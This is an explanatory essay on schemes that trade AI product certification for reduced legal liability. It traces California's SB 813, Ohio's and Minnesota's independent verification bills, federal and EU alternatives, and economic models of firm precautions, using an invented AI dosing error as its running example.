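# Certifying AI products in exchange for reduced liability, and what past schemes teach

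## How a certificate can change who pays for harm

Certification in exchange for reduced liability is a bargain between a government and the companies that make risky products. A company submits its product, or its way of working, to an approved certifier, which may be a private firm or a public agency. If the certifier finds that the company meets a stated standard, it issues a certificate, and the law then makes the company less likely to pay for harm, or makes it pay less. This benefit is called liability relief. Michigan offered it to drug makers in 1995, and the US Congress offered it to sellers of anti-terrorism technology in 2002. Legislators have since proposed it for artificial intelligence in bills including California's SB 813 and Ohio's HB 628.

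What an injured person loses under such a bargain depends on its legal form, and the forms are easiest to compare when applied to the same injury. In this invented example, a developer sells an AI care assistant that tells patients at home which medicines to take. The assistant tells a patient who has been prescribed 1 milligram of a blood thinner to take 10 milligrams. She bleeds internally, spends three weeks in hospital and loses $400,000 in bills and wages.

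### The lawsuit with no certificate

The patient has two main routes to compensation. One is negligence, the claim that the developer was careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), restates the state's general rule that people must answer for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". The patient bears the burden of proof, so she has to persuade the court that, more likely than not, the developer fell short of ordinary care and this caused her bleeding. Perhaps its engineers never tested the assistant on blood thinners, or ignored earlier complaints. The evidence for that is in the developer's files, and even with access to them she may be unable to explain why the model produced a 10.

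Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes that when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, courts should let the plaintiff's case go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already have a similar doctrine for defective products.

The other route is product liability. *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the inquiry then moves from the maker's conduct to the product. The patient must prove that the assistant had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused her injury. Lawyers call this strict liability, because a careful maker can still lose. Under the Pennsylvania rule, set out in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023), a seller is liable for a dangerously defective product even after taking "all possible care".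 A plaintiff there can prove a design defect by showing either that the danger is one ordinary consumers would neither know of nor accept, or that the likely harm outweighs the cost of preventing it. A claim over a tenfold overdose looks strong on both tests, since a check against the written prescription would cost little.

She may still lose on a preliminary point, because many courts have held that software is not a "product". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court treated a chatbot as a product where the claims arose from defects such as missing age verification, but dismissed the parts of the product claim that rested on what the chatbot expressed. A developer could argue that "take 10 milligrams" is also expression. No one knows whether that argument would succeed. The Congressional Research Service found in August 2026 that the suits over health-related AI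 were generally at an early stage and had produced no findings on the merits. California's *AB 316* (2025) does bar defendants from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### What a certifier certifies

The AI bills refer to audits, certificates and registers, which are different things. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering records and judging how far they meet a set of requirements. Illinois now requires audits of large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). An audit can find many faults, whereas a certificate is an outside body's formal statement that the product or company meets the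 standard. A register is only a list. Under the version of a California bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, AI auditors would enroll with a state agency, pay a fee and describe their protocols. A legislature can attach liability relief most easily to a certificate, because on any given day a product either has one or does not.

Another body must also examine the certifier's competence and impartiality, a process Carnahan and Phelps call accreditation. Sometimes a government approves certifiers itself. Under the enacted text of SB 813, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a California state agency designates independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The examined company usually pays the certifier. California's law allows payment at market rates but forbids any fee that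 depends on the result. This stops a developer from buying a pass outright, but the certifier still has an interest in being hired again.

The patient's lawyer would want to know exactly what the certifier examined. An organization certificate covers a company's processes and management. Anthropic (2025), the maker of the Claude models, announced one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It was issued by Schellman Compliance, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited. Google holds certificates under the same standard, and Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". An organization certificate for the care assistant's developer would be evidence that the developer had a procedure for assessing risks, but not that anyone had checked the assistant's doses. A product certificate covers a particular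 product, usually a single version of it. It would be more relevant to the patient's complaint, provided that the certifier tested doses and she was using the version it tested.

### The same injury under five forms of relief

Now give the care assistant a product certificate that was valid on the day of the overdose.

With **immunity**, the court would dismiss the patient's claim near the start of the case, even if she had an email in which an engineer warned of tenfold dosing errors. Michigan's law on prescription drugs worked this way. According to Secrest Wardle's *Michigan Drug Immunity Repeal Gives Shot in the Arm to Plaintiffs' Bar* (2023), a maker was immune if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and not withdrawn approval, the drug and its label matched that approval, and the maker had not obtained it by fraud. Before the repeal, the state's supreme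 court called the protection "an absolute defense", as quoted in the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*.

**An affirmative defense** is a fact that defeats the claim if the defendant proves it, even when the plaintiff's case is otherwise sound. The burden of proof is now on the developer, but how hard it is to meet depends on what the developer must prove. If it need only prove that the certificate was in force, it can do so by producing the certificate. For that reason, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis described the affirmative defense in an early draft of SB 813, which made an exception only for intentional misconduct, as "near total immunity". If the developer had to prove that it had continued to comply with the certified standard, the patient could contest much more.

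A **rebuttable presumption** is something the court takes as true until the other side brings enough evidence against it. Under Michigan's *MCL 600.2946*, a court presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the part of the product that allegedly caused the harm met the relevant government standards at the time of sale. The injured person can still win, but must first overcome the presumption.

How much that weakens her case depends on what the court presumes. A presumption that the developer took due care doesn't affect a strict liability claim, which doesn't depend on whether the developer was careful. It may also matter less than it seems to in a negligence claim, since she had to prove carelessness anyway. It weakens her case most when she has no direct proof and wants the jury to infer carelessness from the overdose itself, which is the situation Ramakrishnan's proposal addresses.

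The evidence that can defeat the presumption matters just as much. Under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 anti-terrorism law (*Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies*, 2023), courts presume that a seller has the government contractor defense once the Secretary of Homeland Security has approved its technology. This defense shields companies that built what the government approved. The statute calls the presumption rebuttable, but only evidence of fraud or willful misconduct in the seller's submissions to the Secretary can overcome it, so in practice it is close to immunity. Under such a rule, the engineer's email would help the patient only if the developer had dishonestly kept the problem from the certifier.

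**A cap on damages** limits how much a company pays when it is found liable, without changing how fault is decided. The SAFETY Act caps a seller's total liability for an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance the government requires it to carry, and also bars punitive damages. Suppose the care assistant's developer has a cap of $5 million for each incident. If one patient loses $400,000, the cap changes nothing. If a faulty update gives the same wrong dose to 50 patients, their losses come to $20 million and each recovers $100,000, a quarter of the loss. A cap therefore protects a developer much more in a disaster than in an ordinary accident, and any ranking of protections by strength has to allow for that. Thirteen years after Congress passed the SAFETY Act, no court had yet tested its protections, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor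 Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015).

**Certification as mere evidence of care** is the weakest form. The jury weighs the certificate along with the engineer's email. SB 813 as enacted takes this form, making an audit under an approved standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the earlier draft, had argued that courts could already consider compliance with good standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. The law has long given more weight to breaking a safety statute than to obeying one. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American case law, breaking a safety statute without excuse is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Obeying the statute is usually only evidence for the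 defense.

Some courts do not even let the jury see the certificate. Michael Sullivan, the plaintiff in the Pennsylvania case, was injured when the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed under him. The trial judge barred the manufacturer from presenting evidence that the scaffold met federal and industry safety standards. When the jurors asked to examine a scaffold, defense counsel first covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million, and Mundy upheld the exclusion. The defendants complained that this put Pennsylvania in a small minority of states. A statute that merely let the jury see the certificate would be a real gain for a developer sued there under strict liability.

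### Relief from regulators instead of from lawsuits

Most earlier certification schemes offered regulatory relief (fewer inspections, lighter review of new products or milder enforcement) and did not change liability in lawsuits. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, takes worksites in its Voluntary Protection Programs off its list for routine inspections. If the care assistant's developer had received this kind of relief, the patient's claim would be the same as without a certificate, but an inspector who might have noticed the untested blood thinners would not have visited.

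These schemes provide evidence on whether certifiers catch bad products when the examined company pays them, and whether certified firms have better records than others. They provide much less evidence on how a firm behaves once it no longer expects to pay for injuries, because firms with regulatory relief still expected to pay. Skipping an inspection saves a company some staff time and perhaps a fine, while escaping a mass injury suit could save it from bankruptcy, so liability relief may attract different applicants and give them more reason to press the certifier for a pass. Liability relief may also be harder to undo. A regulator who loses confidence in a scheme can send inspectors back the following month, but withdrawing a certificate may not restore the claim of a patient who was hurt while it was valid.

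Proposals for AI turned to liability for a practical reason. Ramakrishnan describes advance regulation of foundation models, the general-purpose systems beneath products like the care assistant, as "anemic", and a government that seldom inspects products can't offer companies much by waiving inspections.

### Two rival claims

Supporters say that liability relief draws companies into meeting a stricter standard than the law would otherwise require. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout for legislators on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, describes a scheme in which government chooses the safety goals, licensed IVOs turn them into technical criteria, and companies volunteer for a "gold standard" seal. A state could add protection from lawsuits to attract more companies. According to the handout, certified companies then win customers and competitors follow, creating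 a "race to the top". In the care assistant example, the developer would test the assistant on blood thinners to earn the seal, and this test, which it would otherwise have skipped, would prevent the overdose.

Ramakrishnan gives a better argument for outside examiners than the handout does. The threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating their own risks, because whatever they find may later help a plaintiff. Neutral experts with the power to investigate would correct that. But this is an argument for oversight, and Ramakrishnan does not present it as a reason to give up liability in return.

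The opposing claim is that companies would gain legitimacy from a certificate for what they already do, and then have little reason to do more. The California committee's analysis predicted a "check-the-box" approach to safety and a race to the bottom among certifiers competing for clients. It added that businesses deploying a certified system do better not to look for its dangers if only intentional misconduct can make them liable. A home-care agency, for example, would have a reason not to read complaints about odd doses.

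Both accounts predict many certificates and satisfied certificate holders, so neither fact helps us choose between them. They differ on whether fewer people are hurt under the scheme than would have been hurt without it. Comparing certified with uncertified products does not settle this. Suppose certified care assistants cause 2 serious overdoses a year for every 10,000 patients and uncertified ones cause 4. If the certified makers' assistants caused 4 before the scheme began, and nothing else changed, certification halved the harm. If they already caused only 2, the gap is a selection effect, meaning it existed before certification, and patients gave up their claims without becoming any safer. If they caused 1, the scheme doubled the harm, even though certified assistants still look twice as safe as uncertified ones.

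The comparison also depends on what would exist without the scheme. That might be ordinary liability alone, or it might be a compulsory audit like the one in Illinois, which would let outsiders examine the developer's work without having to reward the developer for taking part. The number of lawsuits can't be used to measure injuries, because reduced liability discourages people from suing. Claims would fall even if the care assistant kept giving the same wrong doses.

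## What AI bills have offered in return for certification

Successive versions of California's SB 813 offered AI developers three different levels of protection from liability in less than eighteen months. The first version came close to immunity, while the one that became law gave almost no relief. Bills in Ohio and Minnesota proposed much more protection than that law. Congress and the European Union have considered or adopted arrangements that rely less on reducing liability in exchange for certification, or do not rely on it at all.

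### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. On March 26 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a plan for certifying AI. Later versions, which CalMatters has collected, changed who would supervise the certifier and the reward for certification.

| Version | Who approves certifiers | Effect on an injured person's claim |
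|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney General | Certificate is an affirmative defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | Attorney General | Court presumes that the developer of a certified product took reasonable care |
| January 5, 2026 | A new AI commission | None |
| July 2, 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | An audit of the system is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
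| Signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

Under the March version, the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, an early name for IVOs. Any defendant, not only the developer, could have relied on a certificate in force at the time of the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

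The committee also doubted that anyone would supervise the certifiers properly. The Attorney General had to designate at least one certifier, could not modify its plan, and would learn about its independence from the certifier's audit of itself. A certifier whose plan covered one part of the AI market could still certify products in another. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that it was one of only a handful of bodies likely to qualify.

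The committee nevertheless approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025, after McNerney accepted amendments. By May 2025, these had removed most of the bill's protection from liability. Certifiers would examine specific models and applications instead of companies, and only developers would benefit. The affirmative defense became a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could overcome with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In the care assistant example, the engineer's email about tenfold dosing errors would probably have been enough. The patient's product liability claim would have gone ahead as before.

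The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill that month. When it moved again on January 5, 2026, McNerney's own amendments removed the presumption. The Senate passed this version 31–7. At a hearing on July 1, McNerney and the Assembly's privacy committee agreed on amendments that added the sentence making an audit relevant evidence.

### Who wanted the trade

Supporters argued mainly that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation. A group of academics and civil society experts told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that independent experts could keep safety standards current while remaining answerable to government. The bill's original findings added that a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and promote "heightened care". The findings did not explain why a developer with less to lose would take more care, but the implied reason is that the certifier would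 require it.

Whether that works depends on what the certifier demands. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, pointed out that a certifier might set poor standards. A court can give such standards little weight under ordinary negligence law, but under the affirmative defense, meeting them would have defeated the claim. A coalition of child-safety and technology-policy groups imagined a certified armed drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would keep its defense even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate. The coalition wanted legislators to regulate AI directly, as they do other dangerous products. SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill, would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards. The committee thought that bill would have set a floor for safety, while SB 813 set a ceiling, because a certified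 developer had no legal reason to do more.

These objections are strongest against the March 2025 text and much weaker against the May version, under which evidence of carelessness could overcome the presumption.

Another dispute is whether developers need a legal reward at all. The committee suggested that a certificate might attract them by earning the trust of customers and government buyers. Fathom also relied on this "race to the top" argument in its letters. If Fathom is right about the market, there is less reason to also give up injured people's claims. Fathom kept supporting SB 813 after the bill lost its liability relief, although a sponsor may simply accept whatever it can get passed.

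The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress all opposed the original March 2025 version, even though it offered their members almost complete protection. The Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "significant harm" and "heightened care" were undefined, that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise, and that the plan excluded industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to work through established standards bodies instead. After the presumption was removed, TechNet objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to a January 2026 analysis on CalMatters. TechNet therefore cared about liability relief, but not enough to support a new state scheme with uncertain rules.

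The largest AI developers have been more willing to accept outside examination without a reward. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's compulsory audits for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic also supported the final SB 813, arguing that IVOs could "check the homework" of developers by testing advanced models themselves. This support is evidence that frontier companies will cooperate without being offered immunity. The evidence is weaker for smaller firms, because an audit may cost them more relative to revenue and a single lawsuit may put them out of business.

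### What California enacted

The final changes to SB 813, made in August 2026, went beyond liability. The July version directed a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the legal minimum and another for substantially exceeding it. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that this work would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Later in August, the Legislature dropped the commission and both sets of standards. The Assembly then passed the bill 67–6, the Senate agreed 37–0, and the governor signed it on September 9.

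The enacted text on CalMatters gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how a body can qualify as an IVO. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that take into account failures such as misleading audit reports, poor documentation, and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report annually on its methods, its funding, and any changes to its governance, but can redact trade secrets and security information.

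The independence rules became looser within days. A version dated August 24 defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The August 26 version, which became law, removed the word "financial" and added the rule that lets the assessed company pay the IVO at market rates. This is more practical, since someone has to pay for the work, but an IVO could now earn most of its income from one developer and still qualify if the agency accepted its safeguards.

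The definition of an audit also changed. On August 24, it meant checking whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. It now means checking the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. The Legislature also removed the words "on the system or model" from the sentence about evidence in court. The care assistant's developer could therefore ask a jury to consider an audit of its management procedures, even if the auditor never tested the assistant's doses.

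The jury could still give that audit little weight, and the patient could use it too. If the auditor had recorded that nobody was responsible for checking doses, the report would help her case. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the final bill, argued that the sentence could lead courts to expect voluntary audits, so that a company without one would look careless. Under the statute, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, which addresses only part of that concern.

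SB 813 doesn't require companies to hire an IVO, or IVOs to issue certificates. California has set up a way to approve IVOs but hasn't decided what a company gets for passing their review. The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The state has until January 1, 2029 to open the register, according to CalMatters, a year after the deadline for the IVO criteria.

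### Ohio's offer: a presumption that is hard to defeat

Ohio's *H. B. No. 628*, introduced by Representative Mathews, would offer much stronger relief and is more precise than any version of SB 813 about what a certificate covers.

To be licensed as an IVO, an organization must give the state attorney general a plan naming the risks it will verify. For each risk, it must propose an acceptable level of mitigation, a measurable outcome that shows whether a product reaches that level, and a way to keep checking after approval. The plan must also cover what developers have to disclose, how the IVO will order corrections, and when it will withdraw a verification. The attorney general can license the IVO for only some of those risks. An advisory council may take over this work, and its members cannot own shares in AI companies except through funds.

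Verification is voluntary. The IVO must monitor each product it has verified and withdraw the verification if the developer stops cooperating, breaks its own governance policies or ignores an order to correct a fault. If a verified product causes material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to prevent, the attorney general must revoke the IVO's license, but may first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. The risk of losing its license over one bad approval gives an IVO a strong reason to refuse a product that it might otherwise approve for fear of losing a client.

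An IVO can also change its technical requirements, and the change takes effect as soon as the IVO notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to object. If the objection succeeds, the IVO gets another 30 days to revise its plan and decide whether to reassess products. A patient injured during those months could face a presumption based on requirements that the state later found inadequate.

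The presumption applies if a licensed IVO had verified the product at the time of the injury, the injury arose from a risk covered by both the license and the verification, and the product belonged to any market segment named in the license. In an overdose case, verification for medication errors would therefore help the care assistant's developer, but verification for privacy risks would not.

If the conditions hold, the court presumes that the defendant is not liable. This goes further than California's presumption of reasonable care because it covers product liability claims as well as negligence, and the text does not limit it to developers. To overcome it, the patient must prove two things by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The first is that the defendant did at least one of the following:

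- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- used material misrepresentations or omissions to obtain the verification;
- failed to keep to what it had told the IVO;
- failed to satisfy a condition on which the verification expressly depended;
- failed to tell the IVO about newly identified risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards, or other information it had to disclose;
- failed to carry out a correction that the IVO ordered.

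The second is that this conduct was a proximate cause of her injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

The list does not include ordinary carelessness. Suppose the developer's engineers never thought to test the assistant on blood thinners, and the IVO never asked them to. Even if the patient showed that a sensible engineer would have run the test, she would lose unless she could prove that the omission was reckless or broke one of the developer's commitments to the IVO. If instead an engineer discovered the tenfold errors after verification and nobody told the IVO, the patient could defeat the presumption by proving that this silence led to her overdose. Even after defeating the presumption, she would still have to prove negligence or a defect, as in an ordinary case.

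The list encourages developers to be honest with their certifier, because they can lose their protection if they hide a known danger. It gives them less reason to look for dangers the certifier has missed, so whether they do depends largely on the monitoring requirements in each IVO's plan.

### Minnesota's version

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) shares most of this design, including the three conditions for a presumption against liability. The state's commissioner of commerce would license the IVOs and would have to delegate licensing and auditing powers to an advisory council.

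The main difference is that SF 4636 does not specify how an injured person can overcome the presumption. Judges would have to decide how much evidence she needs and whether showing ordinary carelessness is enough. Their decisions could make the Minnesota presumption much weaker than Ohio's, but a developer would have to decide whether to pay for verification before knowing how judges would rule.

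The Minnesota bill would also require IVOs to keep more records than the Ohio bill would. Under the Ohio bill, an IVO must keep the documents behind its annual report for ten years. The Minnesota bill adds all records of how the IVO assessed and monitored each product. A patient who needs to show what the developer disclosed would be more likely to find proof in those records.

SF 4636 was introduced in March 2026. TechNet described HB 628 as a proposal in a letter that the California Assembly's privacy committee quoted in July. Ohio's two-year legislative session ends at the turn of the year, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Assembly committees reviewed developments elsewhere in July and August, in analyses on CalMatters. They reported Illinois's compulsory audits but no state that had given certified AI developers protection from lawsuits.

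### Two federal alternatives

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would offer AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. A developer would have to publish documents describing how its model works, how it has performed in tests and what instructions shape its behavior. The developer would also have to explain the model's known limits and failures to the doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use it. In return, people could not sue the developer over the model's errors when a professional used the product to serve a client. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct.

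The care assistant's developer would get no immunity under this bill, because the patient used the product at home without a professional. If her doctor had relied on it to choose the dose, she might have had to seek compensation from the doctor instead. Professionals who know a product's limits are meant to catch its mistakes. But no outside examiner has to check the developer's documents first, so the bill depends on developers disclosing those limits accurately and on professionals having time to use the disclosures.

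The Great American AI Act would make outside examination compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction. According to the Assembly privacy committee's summary on CalMatters, a federal center would license IVOs, and large developers of frontier models would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would see unredacted records and assess the developer's compliance and the quality of its safeguards. The center could refer problems to the US Attorney General.

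The summary mentions no liability relief for audited companies. As with Illinois's audits, the government would not need to reward companies for taking part. But a mandate covers only companies above its threshold and needs enough political support to pass, so supporters of voluntary certification can still argue that it would reach smaller developers sooner.

### Europe separates market access from compensation

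The European Union also gives companies a legal benefit for meeting standards. Under its AI Act, if a high-risk system follows an officially recognized European standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" makes the product easier to sell and to defend to an inspector, but it does not decide whether an injured person receives compensation.

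The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so a European patient suing a developer would not first have to argue that point, as she might in an American court. Judges must consider relevant safety requirements when deciding whether a product was defective, but a developer that met them can still be held liable.

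Breaking safety rules affects liability more than following them does. If the patient shows that the care assistant violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes the assistant was defective. The developer can try to rebut that presumption. Compliance is a defense only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, so a developer that followed a voluntary standard would struggle to use it.

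The directive also prevents national laws from excluding or limiting a company's liability to the people the directive protects. An EU country that copied Ohio's presumption therefore probably could not apply it to these claims. It could still offer certified developers faster approvals or help with compliance, but the patient would keep her right to sue.

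## Economic models of when liability relief makes products safer

Whether liability relief makes a company more careful depends on what the company would have done without it. A company that already takes more precautions than the certifier requires can save money by cutting back, while one that takes fewer has to improve to qualify. Economists have modeled both cases, and their results depend heavily on whether the company could afford to pay for the harm it might cause.

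### Shavell's case for using both liability and regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, published the standard analysis in 1984. In the draft version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), each company chooses its spending on precautions to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is the spending, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, q is the chance that the victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y, since a company can't pay more than it has. The best spending for society minimizes x + p(x) × h, which counts all the expected harm. A company therefore spends too little if victims sometimes fail to sue or if the harm could exceed its assets.

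Regulation avoids that problem, but in Shavell's model the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on safety and more dangerous ones spend too little.

Shavell usually recommends combining regulation with liability. In his numerical example, the harm a company could cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and under regulation alone the best standard requires $86.12 of precautions. If companies are also liable, have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the regulator can lower the standard to $70, because all but the least dangerous companies will spend more than that anyway. If they have only $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so the best standard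 is again $86.12. In that last case, a government could abolish liability without making any company less careful. But it would not need to offer this as a reward for meeting the standard, because the standard in Shavell's model is compulsory.

In a later paper, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage Of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2011), Shavell argues that complying with regulation should not protect a company from negligence claims, because courts spend less on checking precautions than regulators do. Suppose sprinklers reduce a restaurant's risk of fire from 4% to 1%, and finding out whether a restaurant has them costs $500. An inspector who checks every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, so if restaurants have sprinklers, it spends an average of $5 per restaurant. Courts can therefore examine many precautions that inspectors don't have time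 to check.

The same reasoning applies to certifiers, because under immunity no court would examine the precautions missing from their lists. The argument assumes that courts judge precautions accurately and that companies can pay what they owe.

### A rich firm and a poor firm

A numerical example shows the effect of a certificate. Suppose a faulty update to the care assistant could give overdoses to 250 patients, who would each lose $400,000, or $100 million in total. The chance of this is 10% with no precautions, 4% with standard precautions costing $1 million, and 2% with extra precautions that bring total spending on precautions to $2.5 million. Assume that every victim sues, that the developer is liable even if it was careful, and that it minimizes its expected costs. One developer can pay the full $100 million, while another has only $12 million in assets.

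| Precautions | Chance of accident | Rich firm's expected cost ($m) | Poor firm's expected cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 |
| Standard | 4% | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 0.48 = 1.48 |
| Extra | 2% | 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 | 2.5 + 0.24 = 2.74 |

The rich firm takes the extra precautions. The poor firm takes none, because even standard precautions cost $1 million and reduce its expected payment by only $720,000. Most of the benefit would go to patients it could never compensate. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this situation in detail.

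Suppose both firms can now spend $1 million to get a certificate that requires standard precautions and grants immunity, so that they pay nothing if the accident happens. The rich firm drops its extra precautions and saves $3.5 million, but its expected harm doubles from $2 million to $4 million. The poor firm adopts standard precautions and saves $200,000, and its expected harm falls from $10 million to $4 million.

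With one firm of each kind, the certificate reduces total expected harm from $12 million to $8 million. If there are more than three rich firms for every poor one, it increases total harm. Patients also lose compensation. The rich firm's victims recover nothing under the scheme, though they would have recovered all their losses without it. The poor firm's victims lose at most a share of $12 million.

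The same calculation for other levels of wealth gives a less favorable picture of immunity.

| Firm's assets | Precautions under full liability | Precautions when immunity is on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10m | None | None; the firm does not apply |
| $10m to $16.7m | None | Standard |
| $16.7m to $75m | Standard | Standard |
| Over $75m | Extra | Standard |

A firm with $8 million in assets expects to pay only $800,000 if it takes no precautions, so it won't spend $1 million to escape liability. Firms with between $16.7 million and $75 million would take standard precautions anyway, so their patients lose their claims without getting safer products. Immunity makes products safer only for firms in a narrow range just above $10 million. Different numbers would move these boundaries, but a firm with very few assets would still not pay much for protection from lawsuits.

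### Why one level of partial relief fails both firms

A legislature might hope to find a compromise by removing only part of a certified firm's liability. Call the share removed r. For the rich firm, standard precautions then cost 1 + 4(1 − r) and extra precautions cost 2.5 + 2(1 − r), in millions of dollars. It keeps the extra precautions if

2.5 + 2(1 − r) ≤ 1 + 4(1 − r)

which simplifies to 1 − r ≥ 0.75. The relief can be at most 25%.

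The poor firm compares the certificate with doing nothing, which costs it $1.2 million. It applies only if

1 + 0.48(1 − r) < 1.2

which means that 1 − r must be below about 0.42. The relief must exceed about 58%.

No single share meets both conditions. A compromise of 40% would be worse than either extreme, because the rich firm would drop its extra precautions and the poor firm still wouldn't apply. Total expected harm would rise from $12 million to $14 million.

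These shares apply to expected payments, so they fit a rule that makes lawsuits less likely to succeed, such as a rebuttable presumption. A cap on damages works differently. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for this general distinction between caps and proportional cuts in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. Capping damages at $50 million, half the full amount, doesn't reduce the payment of a firm that can pay only $12 million. In this example, the cap would have to be at least $75 million to keep the rich firm careful and below $5 million to attract the poor one.

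Two levels of certificate could work in theory. Suppose standard precautions earn 60% relief and extra precautions earn immunity. The lower level would cost the rich firm $2.6 million and the higher level $2.5 million, so it keeps its extra precautions. The lower level would cost the poor firm $1.192 million, compared with $1.2 million for doing nothing. That saves it only $8,000, so a $10,000 application fee would deter it from applying. To set the levels correctly, a legislature would need to know companies' costs and risks far more precisely than any legislature does. The July 2026 version of SB 813 had two sets of standards but did not attach different levels of relief to them.

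### Reaching the poor firm without relief

Shavell's combination of regulation and liability does better than the immunity certificate here. If the law required standard precautions and left liability in place, the poor firm would have to take them and the rich firm would still choose the extra ones. Expected harm would fall to $6 million, compared with $8 million under the certificate, and patients would keep their claims.

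A compulsory minimum can lead some firms to take more care than it requires. In *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007) consider firms that would profit from neglecting safety almost completely but not from cutting it slightly, because a slight cut saves little and still exposes them to negligence claims. If a regulator rules out severe neglect, such a firm may find it cheapest to take all the care that courts expect. This result requires courts to demand more care than the regulator does, which they could not do if compliance brought immunity. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci note that earlier supporters of immunity assumed regulators were better than courts at deciding how much risk society should accept.

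The example also assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a firm escapes liability by taking reasonable care, and Shavell shows that this lessens the problem of firms that can't pay damages. If courts accepted standard precautions as reasonable, the poor firm would adopt them without any certificate, since spending $1 million would save it $1.2 million. The rich firm would also take only standard precautions. If courts demanded the extra precautions, the poor firm would go back to taking none.

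Compulsory insurance is another option. If the poor firm had to insure against the full $100 million, and the insurer could see what precautions it took and set the premium accordingly, the firm would face the same costs as the rich one and choose the extra precautions. But *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers can't observe how much care a firm takes. An insurance requirement can also keep firms with few assets out of a market where they would have been useful.

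### When courts discourage useful products

That risk of keeping useful firms out underlies the strongest theoretical argument for liability relief. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that courts sometimes wrongly find a safe company negligent for omitting a precaution that would not have helped. Fear of such mistakes keeps some safe companies from launching products. The public loses if the product would have been worth more to society than to its maker, as a new drug might be. A regulator can then help by judging products in advance and reducing liability for those it considers safe.

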